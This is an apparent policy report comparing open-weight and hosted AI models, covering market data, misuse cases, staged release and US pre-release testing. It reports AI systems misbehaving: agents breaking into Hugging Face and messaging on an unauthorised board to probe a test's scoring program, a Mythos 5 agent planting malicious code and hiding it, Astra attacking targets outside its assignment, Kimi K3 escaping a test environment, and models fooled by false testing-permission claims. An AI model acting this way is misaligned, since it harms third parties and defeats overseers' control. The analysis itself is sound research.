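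Vercel's customers seem to divide their work accordingly. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic received at least 72% of the money spent on coding agents, back-office agents and building apps, where mistakes have serious consequences. Some of these customers may be paying for a developer they trust and others for better results from Claude, but spending data can't separate the two reasons.

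Customers also switch models quickly. On Vercel's gateway, changing models takes one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix. In July, 81% of tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier.

This supports the argument that a second trusted release should get credit for keeping people who might otherwise leave. It also shows that keeping a trusted model available may not be enough to keep them. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, although nobody had withdrawn its models. In personal assistants, most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek, probably because DeepSeek's models were cheap.

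### Whether trusted releases win users

American companies have released several open-weight models since Chinese developers took the lead, and some have been very popular. Lambert and Brand compare a model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. After 180 days, the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss had about 20 times as many downloads as that benchmark. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had 11 times as many as its benchmark after 60 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below its benchmark throughout.

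Chinese models' lead over American models in total downloads kept growing despite these releases, from 23 million in August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, to 428 million in March 2026. Without gpt-oss, the lead might have grown more. Lambert and Brand do not try to isolate the effect of any one release, and their totals can't show whether people who downloaded gpt-oss would otherwise have chosen Qwen, a hosted model or nothing.

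There is less evidence about other releases. Meta published Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, and according to a Reuters report in The Standard, it can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. People who use it that way won't appear in gateway data. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 82,506 models that others have adapted from Google's models, but this total does not separate Gemma 4 from earlier releases.

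In its analysis of Kimi K3, Vercel describes demand for the model as new rather than diverted, because older Kimi models lost little volume when K3 arrived. That rules out a large shift from older Kimi models, but K3's users could have come from Claude or Gemini. To find out, Vercel would have to follow the same teams before and after the release and compare them with similar teams that did not adopt K3.

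The decline of Meta's Llama is the closest example in the data to losing a good trusted model. In January 2025, Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand counted on OpenRouter. Meta released Llama 4 that April, but by August its share was zero, and Chinese developers had taken its place. Anyone could still download Llama, but users had better choices.

When an American model family fell behind, many developers moved to Chinese models, as supporters of American open weights would predict. Those models were not necessarily unverified. DeepSeek is a named company whose models outsiders have tested, with mixed results. The OpenRouter data covers only the ten most popular open models each month, so Llama's zero means that no Llama model made the list. The data would also miss an anonymous upload with a few thousand users.

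### Derived models and lost origins

A *derived model* is a model made by adapting another, usually by fine-tuning it. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of new derived models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. They relied on a tag on each model's page that names the model it was adapted from, so they missed derived models without the tag.

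A model released under a trusted developer's name may be derived from another country's model. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, with some funding from a government programme. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, was built on Qwen, another Chinese model, as was a model from the Japanese laboratory Abeja that Japan's government also helped fund. The AI Wire reports that most American open-weight releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 were built on Chinese models.

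A hospital that chose Rakuten's model because it was Japanese would therefore be running a model derived from DeepSeek's. Rakuten could test the model, train it further and take responsibility for the result, which would give the hospital some protection. But a hidden backdoor in the original might survive that training, as some did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. If the hospital doesn't know the model came from DeepSeek, it won't know to look for CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's models.

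The origin of a file can be just as unclear. Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, a file format for that purpose, and someone has to convert a model's original weights into it. Hugging Face found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which the Qwen team had published 54.

Most of the others are probably harmless, and many may have almost no users, since 85.6% of all models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. But a person who picked one at random would almost certainly get a file that Alibaba had not made, even though the official weights were available all along. People may choose a conversion because it fits on their machine, so a developer who wants them to use verified files may also need to publish smaller versions.

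### The attack on Hugging Face

Some users turn to another model because the one they have refuses to help, as Hugging Face did after the break-in of July 2026.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

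METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. In its report, Hugging Face calls the attack the first known case of an autonomous agent carrying out a sustained intrusion on its own initiative.

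When closed models refused to analyse the captured attack code, Hugging Face switched to a quantised copy of GLM-5.2. The refusals were an understandable mistake, because a defender's request to explain an exploit can look much like an attacker's.

A refusal in the middle of an attack affected Hugging Face much as losing access would have. The company immediately switched to an open-weight model, which is consistent with the substitution argument. However, it chose a well-known model from a named developer, and its staff were far better able than most users to judge a model file. Its business is also built around open models, so it had an interest in publicising the story.

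OpenAI's gpt-oss was also available to download, and it had never refused in OpenAI's own hacking tests. Hugging Face may have preferred GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released the month before, because it was more capable. If so, an American open-weight model would have needed similar abilities for Hugging Face to choose it. Hugging Face might also have chosen a hosted model that refused vetted defenders less often.

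### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department issued its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a bypass method, presumably for the model's safeguards.

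Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, though the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because, as Free Press Journal reports, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Its other models remained available throughout.

Vercel's data gives a partial view of where Fable's users went. In the model's first four days, customers sent Fable 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable returned, its daily volume was almost exactly the same as earlier, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before.

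The large share of new users in July doesn't necessarily mean that most of the early users left for good. If 100 teams tried Fable in June and all of them returned in July, alongside 900 first-time users, nine in ten of July's users would still be new. This is plausible because the model was available for only a few days in June but for all of July. The level volume does suggest that some early users cut back or left, unless the new users used it very lightly.

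Many of the early users probably went back to Opus 4.8, which most of them would have been using a week earlier. Anthropic received 61% of spending on the gateway in June, about the same as in April, so there was no mass departure from the company.

Some users may have tried GLM-5.2, which became available through its developer's API on 16 June, four days into the suspension. Vercel recorded a roughly fiftyfold rise in the model's daily tokens by the end of the month. But a capable new model at about a fifth of Opus 4.8's price would have attracted customers anyway, and Vercel doesn't link the rise to the suspension.

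Losing access was less disruptive for Fable's users than for the people in the substitution argument. They had relied on the model for only three days, they could switch to another trusted model from the same company, and they regained access in less than three weeks. If a government closed every good hosted service for a year, far more people might turn to unverified models.

Users of Chinese models could also lose access. According to The Next Web, Beijing has been considering curbs on overseas use of China's best models. A ban could cut foreign customers off from Moonshot's own service and from its future releases, but not from copies of K3 they already had.

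## Reported cases of misuse of open and hosted models

Like other users, people who misuse AI models care about price and quality, but they also want to avoid getting caught. That gives them a reason to prefer a downloaded model, which no host can monitor.

### Sexual abuse imagery

Some people who make sexual images of children care a great deal about avoiding a host. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024.

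The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that analysts found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the totals as 6,310 and 4,512.

The growth was less steady than that comparison suggests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 14% more images and videos combined in 2025 than in 2024. This implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all still images. Still images therefore seem to have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos multiplied. But analysts found almost as many still images in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2024.

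The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher figure of 4,586 still images for 2025, or 1% of all the child sexual abuse images the charity recorded that year. The true share may be higher, since analysts can sometimes tell that an image is artificial only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened.

The Internet Watch Foundation sorts AI-generated child sexual abuse images by severity and by the child's age and sex, but not by the model that made them, so its totals don't show how many came from open-weight models. The evidence linking the images to open-weight models comes from monitoring offenders. Analysts found dark web forums where members advise each other not to use hosted image generators, such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the company might trace them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use these generators.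 The foundation calls open-source models, by which it means models that people can download and modify, offenders' "tool of choice".

The models that offenders exchange are stronger evidence than the advice they give. In December 2025, analysts found 202 models on a single forum, including some trained to reproduce the faces of known victims and child actors. Offenders often share small add-on files made by fine-tuning. These files work only with a base model, so anyone using one offline must also have the base model's weights.

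Some of the add-ons reproduce the likeness of a woman the charity calls Olivia, who is now in her twenties. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight. Offenders can download the add-ons for free, and nobody can take back the copies they keep.

Forums devoted to anonymity probably attract the most cautious offenders, so evidence from them may overstate how much offenders prefer downloaded models. Analysts also found abuse images on chatbot sites on the ordinary web, and they found subscription services that let customers generate images of particular children. Some of these services may run open-weight models, but each has an operator whom police can look for.

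Faked intimate images of adults and teenagers are harder to connect to open weights. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram networks circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes, with victims in the military and in more than 200 schools and universities. In Britain, children made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. That figure includes images altered with ordinary editing software.

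Many people who make fake nudes use "nudify" apps, which generate them from ordinary photographs. Users may not know whether an app runs an open-weight model or sends the photograph to a hosted one. The harm to the people pictured is well established, but it is unclear how much open-weight models contribute to it.

### PromptLock

Evidence about cybercrime can be misleading in a different way. The security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock used the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss to write malicious scripts while it ran, according to iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware*.

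ESET found samples of the PromptLock ransomware on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University, and his colleagues had built it to demonstrate that language models could carry out a complete attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET updated its report to acknowledge the research but, according to CyberScoop, stood by its original findings.

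PromptLock was a university experiment, not an attack, and ESET had suspected from the start that it was a proof of concept. The case shows that somebody can build ransomware around an open-weight model, but it is not evidence that a criminal had done so.

### Break-ins with open-weight models

In 2024, NTIA offered only a tentative example of hackers using an open-weight model, writing that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details. It also thought hackers might not want to spend time and money adding such models to methods that already worked.

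In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek to search for targets and start attacks without supervision. The attacker also exploited flaws by hand, with confirmed effects. The attacker had set up four other Chinese model families as well, so losing access to DeepSeek might not have hindered the attacker much.

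There is little evidence for Forkast's claim that the attacker settled on DeepSeek because safeguards on American models had blocked the attacks. According to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*, the attacker exchanged only ten messages with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and most were checks that the connection worked. Nobody knows what the attacker asked Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, because the attacker had switched off its logs.

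Forkast also reports that the attacker used DeepSeek through the company's own API. If so, this was misuse of a hosted model. DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account, but keeping the model's weights private would not have prevented the misuse.

In a more damaging campaign that followed in August and September, one person or a small team used Cairn, a free program that lets an AI model carry out a break-in step by step, against at least 19 organisations. Unit 42 found that the attackers gained access to or took data from 10 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). The victims included an American teachers' union, where the attackers reached more than a million member records. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the campaign was intelligence gathering linked to China.

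The attackers ran 13 of their 25 operations on GLM-5.2 and the other 12 on two versions of DeepSeek V4. They falsely told the models that the targets had agreed to security testing, and neither developer's models refused. Most of the weaknesses they exploited were familiar, such as weak passwords and outdated software. Unit 42 concluded that AI had let the attackers handle more targets but had not made the attacks more sophisticated. It is unclear whether the attackers ran the weights on their own machines or paid a host.

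Other attackers use models that belong to somebody else. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model, and in the summer of 2026 an attacker's program sent it instructions for scanning the internet, stealing databases and secretly installing cryptocurrency-mining software. The decoy recorded an attempt but no successful break-in. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), hijacking a model hides the attackers' identity, avoids account bans and leaves the owner with the bill. A company that downloads an open-weight model for privacy can therefore end up supplying it to criminals if it leaves the server unprotected.

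### GTG-1002 and other misuse of Claude

Hosted models have also helped people break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

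The company spent the next ten days tracing the operation. It closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its systems for detecting similar attacks.

Anthropic noticed only after a sustained attack, by which time a handful of intrusions had succeeded. The attackers had persuaded Claude to help by pretending to work for security companies, much as the Cairn attackers later did with GLM and DeepSeek. The group that used Claude also seems to have given other teams access to victims' networks, and closing a Claude account doesn't remove intruders from those networks.

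Claude's mistakes hindered the attackers too. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check its results. Outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's account of the campaign because the evidence comes largely from the company's own logs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other operations that used Claude, which the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One suspected Russian espionage group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. In another case, criminals stole an organisation's API key, the code that identifies a customer to the service. They used it to attack others for about three weeks, which shows that a host that bans known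 criminals can still miss those who appear to be legitimate customers.

Hosts also lose control of what their models produce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. Banning the seller would not disable the copies customers had already bought.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. This is encouraging, but some misuse may have escaped detection, and many attackers may have lacked access to Mythos.

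*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking over a year. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase.

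### Why the number of cases cannot rank the two

Guru and colleagues chose those 832 accounts from a larger number of banned accounts because they had enough detail to analyse, so the figure is not a count of all the hackers who used Claude. Anthropic likewise selected the cases in its September 2026 report for being notable and new. Even a complete list from Anthropic would include only the people it caught misusing its own models.

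Still, Anthropic has a team that looks for misuse using detection software, tips from partners and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Nobody has an equivalent view of how downloaded models are used. IT Brew reports that Unit 42 could read the July attacker's instructions to DeepSeek because an AI agent had accidentally put the attacker's files on the internet. Without that mistake, there might have been no sign of which model the attacker used.

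Unequal detection rates can badly distort the public record of misuse. Suppose 1,000 people misuse hosted models and another 1,000 misuse downloaded ones. If hosts detect and report 20% of the hosted-model cases, while investigators happen to discover 1% of the downloaded-model cases, the public will hear of 200 cases involving hosted models and 10 involving downloaded ones. Hosted models will appear to be misused 20 times as often, although the real numbers are equal.

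Reported cases can also overstate open models' share of misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts read forums where offenders recommend downloaded models, so they will see a lot of such misuse. A host that doesn't look for abuse, or doesn't publish what it finds, will add no cases to the record, however many criminals use its service.

Success rates are also a poor basis for comparison. The Cairn attackers got into or took data from 10 of at least 19 organisations, whereas GTG-1002 succeeded against a handful of about 30, but the campaigns took place almost a year apart and had different targets. Investigators could make a fairer comparison by taking a random sample of break-ins and trying to establish which model, if any, the attackers used in each. They would still miss cases in which the attackers left no trace of the model.

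### Established harm and added harm

Investigators have established that people use open-weight models to create abuse images, and both open-weight and hosted models to break into organisations. It is harder to show that publishing the weights added to the harm. The evidence for this is fairly strong for child abuse imagery, because many offenders avoid hosted models and exchange add-ons that require downloaded ones. Without open weights, some offenders would have had to risk identification or give up the new methods.

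The case is weaker for the break-ins. The Cairn attackers might have used a hosted model with the same false story, as GTG-1002 did. The host might then have caught them before they reached all 19 organisations but, as with GTG-1002, perhaps not in time to protect every victim.

More serious attacks with open-weight models are plausible. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Uren (2026) predicted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that open-weight models would soon be capable of similar hacking. In later laboratory tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. There appears to be no public case of an open-weight model starting such an attack without a person directing it.

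There also appears to be no public case of a biological attack carried out with help from either kind of model. Anthropic has said that people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned the accounts and reported them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because it runs the service. If somebody did the same work with a downloaded model, the authorities might learn of it only from a suspicious purchase, an informant or the attack itself.

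## Staged release and testing before release

In a staged release, the developer publishes the weights last because it can't watch what people do with a downloaded model. A few people use the model first, then more, and each new group may expose a problem while the developer can still switch the model off.

### From internal tests to published weights

The table shows one possible order. A developer might combine two stages or skip one.

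| Stage | Who can use the model | Evidence needed to open the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | The developer's staff | A test environment that the model can't get out of |
| Outside evaluation | Government institutes and independent testers | Internal results, including the worst that fine-tuned copies can do |
| Vetted users | Chosen companies and researchers | Outside testers' findings, and a way to check who the users are |
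| General hosted access | Anyone with an account | Safeguards that have withstood determined attackers, and a working system for catching abuse |
| Published weights | Anyone, permanently | Results showing that the risk is acceptable even with every safeguard removed |

Even internal tests can harm outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one, and Anthropic's models attacked three other organisations. According to Just Security, both companies found out only days or weeks later. Security researchers cited by MacCarthy say Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

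Tse and colleagues want outside auditors of an open-weight model to have access to its weights and internal activity, not just an ordinary account, because attackers will have that access too. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the developer changes the training data, the tools the model can use or the way it is released. Publishing the weights of a hosted model changes how it is released, so the developer shouldn't rely on the tests it ran for the hosted version.

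General hosted access gives the developer evidence that is hard to get in a laboratory, because thousands of users will try things the testers never thought of. But the model they use has its safeguards on, so a few months without serious problems on the developer's servers do not show what will happen when people can remove those safeguards.

A developer can reverse any of these steps except the last, since it can't recall downloaded weights. The same weights may also become more dangerous after publication, as people find better ways to fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools. By then the remaining defences are mostly outside the model, such as fixing vulnerable software or screening DNA orders.

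The evidence for the last stage may also be impossible to get. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that it would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be "difficult or impossible". Requiring proof of safety could therefore stop the publication of leading models altogether, while requiring only that testers find nothing alarming would let through dangers they had missed.

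In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories, and released it in stages. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. It released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Staging the release was a reasonable way to gain time, but harmless use of a small version is weak evidence of how people will use a more capable one.

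Meta's release of LLaMA went wrong at the vetted-user stage. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy online. Because Meta had given researchers the weights themselves, a single leak was enough to make the model public.

### The restricted releases of Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding software flaws, and strictly limited its release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Zhang notes that Anthropic did not release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave approved users access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic kept the weights, so these users could not leak the model as somebody had leaked LLaMA.

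Such a programme gives maintainers of important software time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. They seem to have had a useful head start, since K3 still trailed the leading American models at hacking in July. The benefit depends on how many flaws the approved users repaired in that time, so that is a better measure of the programme than how many organisations joined.

Vetting users does not make the model trustworthy. MacCarthy cites a report by Britain's AISI about an agent running on the later Mythos 5. The agent followed its instructions in an unintended way, tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project, and tried to hide what it had done when somebody noticed. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also showed that the developer did not have the final say over access.

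OpenAI restricted one ability rather than a whole model. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that on 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the level above "High" in its scheme. Two days later it began giving the model to selected organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities.

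On 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began, AISI published test results for a pre-release version of Astra. The testers had switched off OpenAI's hacking filters. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Customers would have been better off seeing such results before they gave the model access to their systems.

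OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. An internal stage is meant to stop such releases, and tests that never stop one are of little use. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi's *AI #195* describes as matching Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general ability.

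A developer of open-weight models could copy Anthropic's approach for a few months before publishing the weights, but it could not enforce OpenAI's division between ordinary and hacking requests afterward, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the weights of these models, so their experience doesn't show when publishing would be safe.

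### Tiers and release zones

Two proposals try to set out when a developer should take that last step. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose tiers of access that depend on how safe a developer can show a model to be:

- Most models could remain open to everyone.
- Only credentialed researchers could download a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet researchers in a similar way.
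- Other researchers could experiment with a model in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment that lets them use it without receiving the weights.
- If a developer could not release a model safely in any form, it should not release it.

Özcan and colleagues leave it to government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, because formal international standards take too long. In the meantime, developers follow their own policies. The paper contrasts two developers: Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 in 2025 as potentially dangerous in fields including biological weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general ability. General scores don't measure biological danger, so this comparison doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model was as dangerous, but nobody had required DeepSeek to check whether it was.

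Specialists may also disagree about where to put a threshold. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies focused on specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, and mentioned general-purpose models only as a possible future concern. The RAND Corporation tested general-purpose models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both thought that creating a biological weapon still required considerable expertise, but regulators who read only one report might choose very different tiers depending on which one they read.

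The LLaMA leak shows the risk of the tier that gives weights to credentialed researchers. A developer can sue a researcher who leaks the weights, but it can't get every copy back. Sandboxes avoid this problem and still allow many experiments, but they are expensive to run and may be too restrictive for researchers who need to change the weights freely.

Tse and colleagues use three zones instead. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release and reassesses the model. The developer chooses a zone by considering four factors together:

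- *Deployment environment* is where and how people will run the model, including whether anyone can monitor it.
- *Threat source* is who or what might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and attackers with resources comparable to the developer's own.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do for an attacker. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
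- *Societal resilience* is how well people can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by repairing software quickly.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable one year and too dangerous another. No formula combines the factors, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones.

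| | Tiers | Release zones |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the developer shown that release is safe enough? | Can society absorb the risk that release creates? |
| Who sets the limits | Safety institutes and outside specialists | Developers, using red lines from a companion framework |
| Options short of full release | Downloads for credentialed researchers; sandboxes | Gradual release; access for vetted researchers; approved uses; hosted access while the developer assesses the weights |
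| Most dangerous models | No release | Suspension or postponement, then reassessment |

Z.AI helped write the zone framework and publishes open-weight models. Its GLM-5.3 is a useful test case because Tse and colleagues describe how the company released it but don't assign it a zone. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through its API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations.

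The deployment environment counts against GLM-5.3 because anyone can run it without filters or logs. The threat source also counts against it because one professional team can remove its refusals for everyone else.

GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and it has completed a few simulated break-ins. An attacker's fine-tuned version might do better. Resilience varies because many Firefox users receive fixes quickly, while a small company may leave old software in place for years. Attackers can use the same weights against either.

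For hacking, this evidence points to the yellow zone. A green rating would mean that the risk was broadly acceptable even if someone removed the model's refusals or fine-tuned it to do harm, which is hard to claim for a model that can write these attacks so cheaply. The results also don't establish that the model crossed one of the companion framework's red lines, as a red rating would require. A full assessment would also have to cover biology and large-scale manipulation.

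Z.AI's gradual release fits the yellow zone, but Tse and colleagues list its last step, full publication of the weights, under green. Z.AI may have concluded that the risk had become acceptable by the time it published the weights, or it may think a gradual release is enough for a yellow model even when it ends with unrestricted weights. In the second case, the yellow zone does little more than delay publication. If Z.AI had published the model's zone and the reasons for it, readers would know which explanation is correct.

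The company also has a commercial interest in rules that let it keep publishing, and under this system it judges its own models. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits for the most capable releases, but they set the amount of testing partly by comparison with the best closed models. An open-weight model well below that level needs only a simplified evaluation. So as closed models improve, an open-weight model with the same hacking ability will need less testing, unless that ability crosses a fixed red line.

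### The June order

The US government has its own, narrower scheme for testing models before release, based on an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

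Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, as A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the order forbids interpreting it as a licensing or clearance requirement. The order therefore created no government permit, unlike the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Fable 5 ten days later.

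The administration finished the detailed rules in August but didn't publish them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that they were still unpublished on 10 September. Most public information about the rules comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

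According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), developers must keep a model in a high-security environment during the review, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. The rules don't clearly define which models count as state of the art or as a national security risk. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. This lets officials test nearly the same model that customers will get, but leaves the developer little time to fix any problems they find. By then it is also too late to filter the training data, which is the most durable safeguard.

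The NSA has a leading role in the programme. According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models but would not say which companies are taking part.

### Leaving out open-weight models

The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that officials told AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the reviews would not cover open-weight models. That decision may have been provisional, since *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the meeting said they were considering adding these models. About a week later, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the leading closed ones, according to *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026). There appears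 to be no public confirmation that open models have been included.

The White House did not explain the exclusion. Reviewing a model could be useful even if anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards, though Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests it would be fairly pointless. The June order calls for tests of hacking ability, which a model keeps without its safeguards, and software companies could use the results to decide what kinds of attack to prepare for.

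Tech Brew thinks the more likely motive was to encourage American companies to publish more open-weight models and compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had said the administration wanted the world to prefer American open models. This motive fits the substitution argument, since faster releases from trusted developers would give people more alternatives to unverified models.

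However, these developers could decline a voluntary review, so excluding them from it helps them only if declining would have consequences. MacCarthy believes it would, and calls the programme "voluntary in name only" because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls.

There is also a practical reason to leave out Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, who thinks the scheme was never the right tool for K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The scheme relies on cooperation, and a Beijing company is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. But this does not explain why the government would leave out Meta and other American companies that publish weights.

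The strongest argument against the exclusion is that a finding about an open-weight model can change what people download only if it comes in the weeks before the model is published. Fortune also notes that the exclusion appears to leave out the models Washington worries about most, the Chinese models that keep nearing the American frontier.

The government can still test some of these models early, as CAISI did with K3 before Moonshot published the weights. A formal programme might have given the testers the weights and more time.

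PYMNTS argues that the gap in testing had begun to matter to banks and payment firms choosing between models. Closing it would help them less than they might hope, because the tests are classified and measure whether a model can hack other people, not whether it has a backdoor that would harm the firm using it. Even after a model has been through the full 30-day review, a bank buying it could know nothing new about the risk of a backdoor.

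### Proposals for mandatory testing

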